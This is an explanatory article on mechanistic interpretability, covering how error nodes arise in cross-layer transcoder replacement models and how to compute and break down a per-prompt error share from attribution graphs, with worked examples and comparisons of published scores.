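# Prompt-level error budgets when tracing circuits with replacement models

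## What is a replacement model, and where do its error nodes come from?

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced one particular output. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms people can understand. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the version described here, developed at the AI company Anthropic. A researcher takes a prompt, replaces some of the model's parts with an approximation that people can read more easily, and draws a graph of what influenced what between the prompt and the next word. The approximation is never exact, and whatever it misses on a given prompt enters the graph as error nodes.

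### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of them adds its output to the vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write this for layer $l$ and token $t$ as

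$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads of the layer. Since sublayers only ever add, the vector at any depth is the embedding plus everything that earlier sublayers contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A component "reads" from the stream when it takes the vector as input and "writes" to it when it adds something.

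Attention moves information from one token position to another. Each head computes a pattern, a set of weights for how much each earlier position counts at the current one, and carries content from those positions through a linear map. Computing the pattern is nonlinear, but once the pattern is fixed, everything else the head does is linear. Circuit tracing depends on this linearity.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (a neuron), and multiplies by a second matrix to get its output. Individual neurons make poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Interpretability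 researchers therefore look for features instead, which are learned units that are active on few inputs and often correspond to a concept a person can name.

### Transcoders and what they miss

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features. An SAE describes a model's activations at one point in its computation, but not how the model gets from one point to the next. To trace how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it, a researcher still has to go through all the neurons in between, and the result holds only for the input studied. In an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one input, but this doesn't show whether English surnames would activate the same later feature on other inputs.

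A transcoder gets around the problem by imitating the MLP's computation. It is a sparse network trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) determines how strongly the input activates it, and its decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) is what the feature adds to the output. Training minimizes

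$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalizes inaccuracy, and the second penalizes activity so that only a few features are active on any token. The two terms conflict, and $\lambda$ determines how much accuracy the researcher gives up for a sparser description. Part of the error therefore comes from the researcher's choice to make the transcoder easier to read.

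A per-layer transcoder does this for a single MLP. The features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) read from the residual stream at one layer and help to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, reported preliminary experiments with the design, and Ameisen and colleagues built their graphs on it. If $a^{\ell'}$ stands for the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

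$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can make the graph simpler. Models often repeat or amplify the same information over many layers, and one cross-layer feature can represent the whole chain. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT had only features at layer 1. But Lindsey and colleagues warned that a causal description with such shortcuts probably differs from what the model itself does.

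The reconstruction error at layer $\ell$ and token position $c$ is the true MLP output minus its reconstruction:

$$e^{\ell}_{c} = y^{\ell}_{c} - \hat{y}^{\ell}_{c}$$

Suppose, for example, that the MLP's true output at some layer and position is $(2.0,\,-1.0,\,0.5)$. The only two active features are A, from an earlier layer, which contributes $(1.6,\,0,\,0.2)$, and B, from the same layer, which contributes $(0.2,\,-0.7,\,0.1)$. The reconstruction is their sum, $(1.8,\,-0.7,\,0.3)$, which leaves an error of $(0.2,\,-0.3,\,0.2)$. This error is a vector, with a direction as well as a size, and its squared length is about 3% of the true output's.

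Real errors are larger. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A CLT for Haiku with 30 million features, an average of 235 of them active per token, had an error of 21.7%. Both errors are averages over many tokens.

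### The replacement model and the local replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with its MLPs replaced by the CLT's reconstructions and nothing added to correct the errors. Attention works as before, computing its own patterns. Features at the first replaced layer still receive the true residual stream, but those at the next layer receive a stream that already contains the first layer's error, and the errors compound through later layers. The CLT was also trained only on activations from the original model, whereas its inputs here have been shifted by its own errors.

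Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model by comparing its most likely next token with the original model's. With the largest CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on 50% of prompts. This figure is not a rate for ordinary text, because the test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, in order to exclude trivial predictions.

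A replacement model that gives a different answer from the original model half the time may not reliably show how the original reached its answer. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators (the numbers the model uses to rescale the residual stream before a sublayer) and the reconstruction error at every layer and position. Then they rebuild the computation, freezing the patterns and denominators at their recorded values and adding each recorded error back to its reconstruction as a constant.

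On this prompt, the local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original exactly, by construction. The first layer receives the true residual stream, so adding the recorded error to the reconstruction gives $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$, the true MLP output. The next layer then also receives the true stream, and the same step repeats to the top. Even a broken transcoder with no active features would produce an exact match, because its error would be the entire MLP output. The match therefore doesn't show whether the features work the way the model does. It also holds only for this prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts from it further away. To learn something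 about mechanism, a researcher has to perturb both models in the same way and see whether they respond alike. The degree to which they do is called mechanistic faithfulness.

### The attribution graph

With attention patterns and normalization frozen, and with transcoders in place of the MLPs, the only nonlinearity left in the local replacement model is the threshold that decides whether a feature is active. Between one active feature and the next, everything is linear, and a researcher can split a feature's input exactly into contributions from its sources. The attribution graph records these contributions for one prompt and output. It has four types of node:

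- input tokens, represented by their embeddings
- active features, one node for each feature at each position where it is active
- error nodes, one for each layer and position
- output logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token

An edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from source to target, whether they stay in the residual stream or pass through attention heads with frozen patterns. For two features of per-layer transcoders at the same token, the route through the residual stream is just the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, as Dunefsky and colleagues derived. For an error node, the error vector takes the place of activation times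 decoder. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold, so no part of that input goes unassigned.

In the invented example, suppose a later feature at the same position has the encoder vector $(0,\,-1,\,0)$. Ignoring normalization and counting only input from that one MLP output, this feature receives 0 from feature A, 0.7 from feature B and 0.3 from the error node. The error made up 3% of the output by squared length but supplies 30% of this feature's input. A different feature with the encoder vector $(1,\,0,\,0)$ would receive 2.0 in total, of which only 0.2, or 10%, comes from the error. How much an error matters therefore depends on which later features receive it, and a figure for reconstruction quality doesn't measure that.

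Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. In the original model, the MLP computed the missing part of its output from the residual stream, but the local replacement model includes that part only as a recorded constant, so its causes can't be traced. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". Any path that a researcher follows backwards from the output stops when it reaches one. Frozen attention leaves a separate gap, since the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it.

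A full graph has roughly a hundred active features per position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Researchers therefore prune the graph, removing nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of nodes about tenfold.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example of a finished graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The 18-layer model completes the invented acronym with "DAG", which is a single token for this model. In the graph, three main paths lead to "DAG", one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features active on each word promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right place in the acronym, and these promote both features for saying "DAG" and the "DAG" logit. Each group of features also has a direct edge to the logit through attention alone. Other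 features, active because the text is inside an acronym and because an N has already appeared, also contribute. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain.

The published diagram of this circuit is much simpler than the graph behind it. Its boxes are supernodes, groups of features that the researchers treat as one unit because they play the same role on the prompt. For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in various spellings and contexts, but on this prompt all that matters about them is that the word begins with D. The diagram shows only selected features and omits the full graph's error nodes, even though it looks like a complete algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behavior such simplified diagrams account for. The diagram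 is a hypothesis, which they then tested by suppressing the groups of features one at a time.

### From error terms to an error budget

Error nodes are older than transcoder graphs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits out of SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small open model. They wrote each activation as a reconstruction plus an error term, $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$, and the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. They kept the errors in the circuit as separate nodes, which distinguished the parts of the behavior they might interpret from the parts their SAEs had not captured. In circuits built from better SAEs, error nodes accounted for a smaller proportion of the total effect, so they suggested that the method could be used to measure SAE quality. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues added error nodes to transcoder graphs, which they list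 among the differences between their work and earlier transcoder circuits such as those of Dunefsky and colleagues. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* now includes error nodes too. According to its PyPI page, it computes the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on each feature and output logit, and transcoders are available for models in the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families.

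Anyone who traces a circuit today therefore gets error nodes along with it. Their measure of quality is usually an average over a large body of text, like the 11.5% above, which doesn't show whether the approximation worked on the one prompt they want to explain. An error budget gives the error share for that prompt, which is the share of influence on the output that starts at error nodes, calculated from one of two scores defined for these graphs. It also shows which tokens and layers the error occurs at and how much pruning adds to it.

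The effect of an error depends on its location as well as its size. In the acronym graph, error nodes at "National" would hardly affect the explanation of D, A and G. The same amount of error at the last position, feeding directly into the features for saying "DAG", would leave part of what produced the answer untraced, however convincing the three paths look.

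## How is the error share of one prompt calculated?

Ameisen and colleagues use a quantity called influence to measure how much of an error node's contribution reaches the output, directly or through a series of features. Both scores in an error budget are sums or averages based on influence. The calculation uses only the edge weights of one attribution graph, so its result applies to one prompt.

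### From edge weights to influence

The researcher first writes the edge weights as a matrix in which each row lists the inputs of one node. The researcher then takes absolute values and divides each row by its sum, so that every node's inputs add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{v,u}$ is the share of node $v$'s input that comes directly from node $u$. For example, if a feature F1 receives 4.0 from an input token and −1.0 from an error node R1, the absolute values are 4.0 and 1.0, and the shares are 0.8 and 0.2.

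Ameisen and colleagues also allow a variant that sets negative weights to zero. F1 would then receive all of its input from the token, and R1 would have no influence through F1. This choice can change the scores substantially, so researchers should state it with any score they report.

$A$ contains only direct inputs. The strength of a longer path is the product of the entries along it. $A^2$ adds up the strengths of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The total over paths of every length is

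$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series has only finitely many nonzero terms, because edges always run from earlier to later parts of the computation and no path can return to its start. The matrix inverse gives the same sum in one step.

Each row of $B$ belongs to one target. The row for an output logit therefore lists how strongly every other node influences that logit. If the graph includes several candidate next tokens, the researcher averages their rows, weighting each by the token's probability $p_t$ (scaled so that the weights sum to 1):

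$$\text{influence}(u) = \sum_t p_t\, B_{t,u}$$

A new implementation should follow the formula instead of the pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published, which would give every node an influence of zero. The pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the vector of token probabilities from the right, which selects the columns of the logits instead of their rows. Those columns contain only zeros because logits have no outgoing edges.

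The choice of target tokens also affects the result. According to its PyPI page, *circuit-tracer* by default includes the most likely next tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training CLTs, uses only the single most likely token. The two methods can give noticeably different results when the probability is spread over several tokens. For example, given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model of Ameisen and colleagues gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. In a graph with many candidate tokens, roughly a third of the weight would go to other answers. To explain that one word, a researcher should calculate the error share from its row alone.

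A node's influence can be thought of as the probability that a random walk backwards from the output reaches it. At each step, the walk chooses an incoming edge with a probability equal to its weight in $A$. It stops at a node without inputs, which is either an input token or an error node.

### The replacement score and the completeness score

The replacement score is the total influence of the input tokens, which is the probability that the random walk ends at a token rather than an error node. Since the walk must end at one or the other, the error share is one minus this score.

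The completeness score looks at single steps instead of whole paths. For each node $v$ that has inputs, let $f_v$ be the fraction of its direct input that comes from tokens and features, and let $w_v$ be its influence on the output. The output itself gets a weight of 1. The score is the weighted average

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v w_v f_v}{\sum_v w_v}$$

A feature that gets 80% of its input from other features counts as 80% complete here, even if those features depend heavily on errors. The replacement score counts only paths that trace back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

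A small invented graph shows the difference. It has one input token, the features F1 and F2, the error nodes R1 and R2, and one output. After the signs are gone and the rows sum to 1, the inputs look like this:

| Node | From the token | From F1 | From F2 | From R1 | From R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.8 | – | – | 0.2 | – |
| F2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | – | – | 0.2 |
| Output | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | – | 0.1 |

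F2 reaches the output only through its direct edge, so its influence is 0.6. F1 has a direct edge of 0.2 and a path through F2 worth $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, which gives it 0.62. The influences of the three source nodes follow from these:

- token: $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.62 \times 0.8 = 0.656$
- R1: $0.62 \times 0.2 = 0.124$
- R2: $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.22$

The replacement score is 0.656 and the error share is 0.344. More than a third of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, even though no node in the graph gets more than 20% of its direct input from an error node.

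For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and is 90% complete, F2 has a weight of 0.6 and is 80% complete, and F1 has a weight of 0.62 and is also 80% complete:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.62 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.6 + 0.62} = \frac{1.876}{2.22} \approx 0.845$$

This is the convention that Zhuo and colleagues spell out in their appendix, where only features and the output enter the average. A program that calculates one minus the error input for every node would produce a different number, because the token and the error nodes have no inputs and so count as 100% complete. Together they have an influence of 1, and the score becomes $2.876 / 3.22 \approx 0.893$. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI doesn't specify which convention the library follows, but it names the file that contains the influence calculation (`graph.py`). Running the library's scoring function on the small graph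 above would show which one it uses, since the score would be 0.845 under the appendix's convention and 0.893 under the other. The replacement score is the same under both conventions, which is one reason to define the error share from it.

### Why long paths lower the replacement score

If every node along a chain takes 10% of its input from errors, $0.9^n$ of the influence traces back to the prompt after $n$ steps. That is 81% after two steps but 48% after seven, the length of the chain of Copenhagen features that per-layer transcoders produced on the Zagreb prompt. Completeness is 0.9 in both cases because it depends on the error at each step, regardless of the number of steps.

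The two scores are in fact linked by a simple equation. A path with $n$ edges passes through $n$ nodes that have inputs, counting the output, so the sum of the weights in the completeness formula is the mean number of edges per path. The numerator of one minus completeness adds up all the influence that enters from error nodes, which is the error share. Under the convention that leaves out source nodes, therefore,

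$$1 - \text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error share}}{\text{mean path length}}$$

In the small graph this gives $0.344 / 2.22 \approx 0.155$, which matches the completeness of 0.845.

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", once with a CLT and once with per-layer transcoders. Each replacement model had 10 million features. Path length appears to account for most of the difference between the two traces.

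| | Completeness | Replacement | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The two graphs have almost the same completeness, but the CLT graph has a higher replacement score because most of its influence starts at the prompt, while most of the influence in the per-layer graph starts at error nodes. Dividing each error share by one minus completeness gives a mean path length of about 2.0 edges for the CLT and 2.9 for the per-layer transcoders. Errors enter both graphs at nearly the same rate per step, but the per-layer paths have almost 50% more steps. Ameisen and colleagues measured path lengths directly on a different prompt, a capital-city analogy, and also found shorter paths with the CLT, averaging 2.3 compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

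Ameisen and colleagues also seem to have left source nodes out of the average when they calculated completeness. If they had included them, their figures would imply a mean path of about 0.95 edges in the CLT graph, or at most 1.03 after allowing for rounding, so hardly any path could have passed through a feature.

Switching from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved the average scores across the evaluation prompts more than any other change of method. Larger feature dictionaries also helped a lot, though with diminishing returns. Part of the CLT's advantage comes from having fewer steps at which an error can enter. If the original model does take the steps that a CLT skips, the shorter graph scores better but describes the mechanism less accurately. A higher replacement score is therefore better evidence of an improvement when the path lengths are similar.

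### Pruned and unexplored nodes count as error

Everything so far concerns the full graph. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then rank the remaining edges by weight times the influence of the node each edge points to, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of the total. This typically leaves about one edge in 500. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to balance readability against the loss of important paths. Hanna and Ameisen used the same values, which are also the defaults in *circuit-tracer*.

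When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count whatever pruning removed as error. The small graph shows why. Suppose a researcher prunes F2, which supplied 0.6 of the output's input. That 0.6 now counts as error. Only the direct edge from the token and the path through F1 still connect the prompt to the output, so the replacement score falls from 0.656 to $0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.26$. If the researcher instead deleted F2 and rescaled the output's remaining inputs to sum to 1, the score would be 0.65, almost unchanged even though the graph had lost the output's largest direct input.

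Ameisen and colleagues give the following figures for one prompt, which asks the model to complete another invented acronym:

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 55 nodes is much easier to read than one of 236, but its completeness is 17 points lower. That loss is larger than the 13 points missing from the 236-node graph in total, so most of what the default graph fails to explain on this prompt is information that the researchers had and chose to leave out. An error budget should give the error share of the full graph first and then the amount that pruning adds. For the small graph, the full graph's error share is 0.344 and pruning F2 adds 0.396, for a total of 0.74. Better transcoders could reduce the first part, and restoring the pruned nodes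 removes the second.

Long prompts raise a similar problem before pruning. Calculating the inputs of every active feature takes a lot of computation, so Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph outwards from the output. They calculate the output's inputs, pick the most influential features among them, calculate those features' inputs, and repeat until they reach a set number of nodes. Features whose inputs they have not yet calculated count as errors. Dunefsky and colleagues had already noted in 2024 that error nodes could represent both the transcoder's mistakes and paths the search left out of the graph.

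*circuit-tracer* stops at 7,500 features by default. With a hundred active features per position, a prompt of more than 75 tokens would exceed this limit, and its error share may partly measure how early the search stopped. A researcher can check this by raising the limit and recalculating the error share. If it drops, the difference came from the search, not the transcoder.

### The effect of the number of active features

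The scores also depend on how many units the graph may contain. For example, using all of the model's own neurons as units reproduces each MLP's output exactly and leaves no error, so the replacement score is 1.0, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out. But a graph of all the neurons would explain very little.

For a fairer comparison, that paper compares replacement scores on 30 prompts at the same L0, the average number of features or neurons active per token. At an L0 between about 10 and 100, the transcoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, scored higher than the model's own MLPs with most of their neurons switched off. TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, did not. A transcoder can therefore get a fairly good replacement score even when a similar number of ordinary neurons would score just as well.

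Zhuo and colleagues offer a more detailed comparison. They trained four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, each with 32,768 features per layer. The CLTs differ mainly in the rule that decides which features are active:

- JumpReLU gives each feature a threshold, and a penalty during training keeps the number of active features down. The researchers aimed for 360 per token but ended up with 452.
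- Per-Layer TopK keeps the 10 strongest features in every layer, for a total of 360.
- Cross-Layer TopK also keeps 360 but picks them from all layers together, so that difficult layers can have more.
- Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares its budget among all the tokens in a training batch. It needs fixed thresholds afterwards to work on a single prompt, and with those it activated only 289 features per token.

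The measure of reconstruction is FVU, the fraction of variance that the reconstruction misses. Both graph scores are averages over the same 100 prompts. On each of these prompts, the model predicted the next word correctly but did not give it a probability near 1, and that word was rare and had not yet appeared in the prompt.

| Architecture | L0 | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
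| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

JumpReLU has by far the worst reconstruction but still comes second on both graph scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more routes through the graph. They also point out that Cross-Layer TopK beats JumpReLU with 20% fewer features, so its lead can't come from having more features.

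Zhuo and colleagues' explanation for JumpReLU is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it because there was no JumpReLU run with 360 features. The number of active features can't fully explain the replacement scores either. Cross-Layer BatchTopK has fewer active features and worse reconstruction than Per-Layer TopK, yet their scores are nearly the same. Path length may explain this. Dividing the average error share by one minus average completeness gives about 3.8 edges per path for Cross-Layer BatchTopK and 4.0 for Per-Layer TopK, so slightly shorter paths could have offset the larger error at each step. They report only averages, without the spread, and differences of about 0.01 between architectures could be due to the choice of prompts.

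Scores from different projects are even harder to compare. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training CLTs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for CLTs trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. On a single GPT-2 prompt, 'The opposite of "large" is', the replacement score was 0.77. These CLTs missed roughly 20–30% of the variance. Cross-Layer TopK missed a similar share, 27%, but its replacement score was only 0.617. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B are much smaller than Qwen3-8B, and the prompts are different, so a score of 0.62 on one model may represent better work than 0.8 on another.

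Draye and colleagues tried training directly for the replacement score and found the results unstable and noisy, so they continued to minimize reconstruction error as a stand-in. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to track progress in training and to flag prompts on which their method works badly, rather than as training targets. Flagging such prompts is also the safest use of the scores for someone studying a single prompt.

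### An error share is not a share of the logit

The calculation discards the signs of the edges, so positive and negative contributions add up in the matrix $A$ even when they cancel in the model. An error share of 34% therefore doesn't mean that errors produced 34% of the output's score.

When inputs cancel, the error share can differ widely from the errors' net contribution. For example, a logit might receive +4 from one feature, −4 from another and +1 from an error node, with the input of both features tracing back entirely to the prompt. The features cancel, so the whole net input of +1 comes from the error, but the error share is only $1/9$, or 11%. If a logit instead receives +5 from a feature and +2 and −2 from two error nodes, the errors cancel, but the error share is $4/9$, or 44%. Setting negative weights to zero changes the two shares to 20% and 29%, which are still far from the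 net contributions of 100% and 0%.

For the same reason, the error share doesn't predict how the output would change if a researcher removed the errors. The researcher can see whether there is much cancellation by looking at the signed edges into the output and into the main features on the path. This takes little effort because the signed weights are already in the graph.

Despite this, some evidence supports using influence to rank features. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's output distribution changed. A feature's influence predicted the size of this change better than its direct edge to the logit did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. The experiment covered only features, though, and unlike a feature, an error node may combine many unrelated things.

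Attention is frozen, so the scores also count influence that passes through an attention head as explained if it started at a token, regardless of what made the head attend to that token.

### Breaking the error share down

The error share is a sum over error nodes, so a researcher can split it up without any new calculation. Summing the error nodes' influence by position shows which parts of the prompt the transcoder handled badly, and summing it by layer shows where in the model the untraced contributions arise. In the small graph, suppose R1 sits at the input token in an early layer and R2 at the last position in a later layer. R1 then accounts for 0.124 of the 0.344 error share, or 36%, and R2 for the other 64%.

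Splitting the error by position can show that a problem affects one part of an explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal at the start of the reply but could not trace them back to anything in the request.

Average reconstruction errors are a poor substitute for influence when splitting a prompt's error by layer. In the Per-Layer TopK transcoder of Zhuo and colleagues, FVU rises from 5–12% in the first few layers to over 40% in layers 15–19 and falls below 4% in the last one. These figures don't show how much of each layer's error reaches the output, so the middle layers may not cause most of the error on a given prompt. Cross-Layer TopK moved part of its budget from the last layers to the middle ones, which improved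 the reconstruction in 27 layers and worsened it in the last nine by up to 2.2 points. The average improved, but a prompt that depends heavily on the last layers could still have a larger error.

The error share can also be divided by where errors enter the graph. The amount that enters at a node $v$ is the node's influence times the fraction of its direct input that comes from error nodes, $w_v(1 - f_v)$. In the small graph this is 0.124 at F1, 0.12 at F2 and 0.1 at the output, which again adds up to 0.344. R2's influence of 0.22 consists of 0.12 that enters through F2 and 0.1 that goes directly to the output. For a supernode, the researcher adds up the amounts for its features. Dividing this total by the sum of the features' influences gives the average fraction of their input that comes directly from errors.

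This is the most useful breakdown for someone with a specific mechanism in mind. Suppose the proposed explanation is that the token activates F1, F1 activates F2, and F2 produces the output. That path has a strength of $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.336$. The other paths from the token add up to 0.32, so the replacement score for the whole graph is 0.656, nearly twice the strength of the proposed path.

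A researcher can also calculate the error share of a single feature on the path by treating it as the target and using its row of $B$. F2 gets 0.2 of its input directly from R2 and $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$ from R1 through F1, so its error share is 0.34. In the acronym example, the same calculation for the features that promote "DAG" would show how much of their input traces back to "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and how much starts at error nodes.

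## How much does the error share differ between prompts, and what raises it?

Ameisen and colleagues report average reconstruction errors of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A researcher tracing one prompt needs to know how far its error could be from the average, but there is little published evidence on this because papers also report graph scores mostly as means. There is better evidence on what raises the error share, including an experiment that changed a single fact in a model and kept everything else about the prompt the same.

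### What an average leaves out

The 11.5% is an average over tokens and layers. Suppose 95% of tokens had an error of 9% and the other 5% had an error of 59%, which would average 11.5%. If the error on the worse tokens rose to 79%, the average would rise by only one percentage point, but a prompt whose answer depends on a few of those tokens would have a very poor graph.

The gap between the two models is about as hard to interpret. Haiku's error is almost twice as large even though its CLT has three times as many features. Haiku is a more capable model, and its features are often more abstract, so there may be more to reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues also trained the two CLTs on different text, using pretraining text alone for the 18-layer model and a mixture of pretraining and finetuning data for Haiku. Researchers can't use these differences to predict the error on a particular prompt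 for either model.

Averages of graph scores have the same weakness. Zhuo and colleagues' best CLT had a mean replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts, which is a mean error share of 0.383. With that mean, every prompt could have an error share close to 0.383, or 47 prompts could have error shares of 0.8 or more and the rest be near zero, though neither extreme is likely.

Adding prompts makes the mean error share more precise, but it doesn't make the mean a better predictor of any single prompt's error share. If error shares had a standard deviation of 0.15 (an assumed figure), the mean over 260 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.01, but individual prompts would still commonly differ from it by as much as 0.3.

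### The prompts behind the published scores

Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on 260 prompts, which were short sequences from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, with its books left out. They kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, as in their test of the replacement model. They kept the set small because generating graphs takes a lot of computation. Zhuo and colleagues consider even 100 prompts a substantial evaluation, since each graph requires a forward pass and then an attribution for every active feature at every position.

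The filter removes trivial predictions and every case in which the model is wrong, although a researcher may well want to trace a mistake. Ameisen and colleagues list five prompts as a random sample of the set. Three read like patent applications, one is film dialogue, and one is about a scientist looking for money to keep students in her lab over the summer. None looks like a conversation with an AI assistant, and the 18-layer model had no chat training. The average scores therefore describe short passages of ordinary written text that the model completes correctly. The error share could be higher or lower for a hallucination, a refusal or a long conversation, and the direction can't be inferred from these averages.

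Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to flag prompts that their method handles badly, which implies that scores differ noticeably between prompts. They also link to individual graphs with especially high or low scores. But they report averages without a standard deviation or range, so we can't tell whether an error share of 0.5 would be unusual for their model.

The few published replacement scores for individual prompts come from different models and transcoders. The gap between 0.61 for the "telephone" prompt and the 0.77 that Draye and colleagues report for theirs may therefore have little to do with the prompts.

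Even for one prompt on one model, the published score depends on which features the researcher keeps. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, studied the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their program sorts features into supernodes automatically. They compared the result with a graph that a person had annotated by hand:

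| | Features in supernodes | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| By hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

These scores count only influence that flows through the grouped features. The unexplained share is 47% in one version and 70% in the other, although the prompt and the transcoder are the same. A gap of 20 percentage points between two prompts in different papers could easily come from how the features were chosen. Comparing prompts requires the full graph, or at least the same rule for choosing features.

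### How often tracing works at all

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the nearest thing to a success rate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper that applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is difficult to quantify precisely. They drew all the paper's case studies from these successes, and they describe the case studies as a biased sample. Readers who have seen only the case studies will probably expect too much from a new prompt.

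The three quarters of prompts without a useful graph did not necessarily have a large error share. A graph can also be useless because the important step was the choice of where to attend, which the method takes as given, or because a feature mattered by being inactive. The researchers also picked the prompts themselves and arrived at the quarter by judging whether they had learned something from each graph. Neither of the two papers reports how well the error share predicted which prompts ended up in that quarter.

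### Unusual text: the refusal that could not be traced

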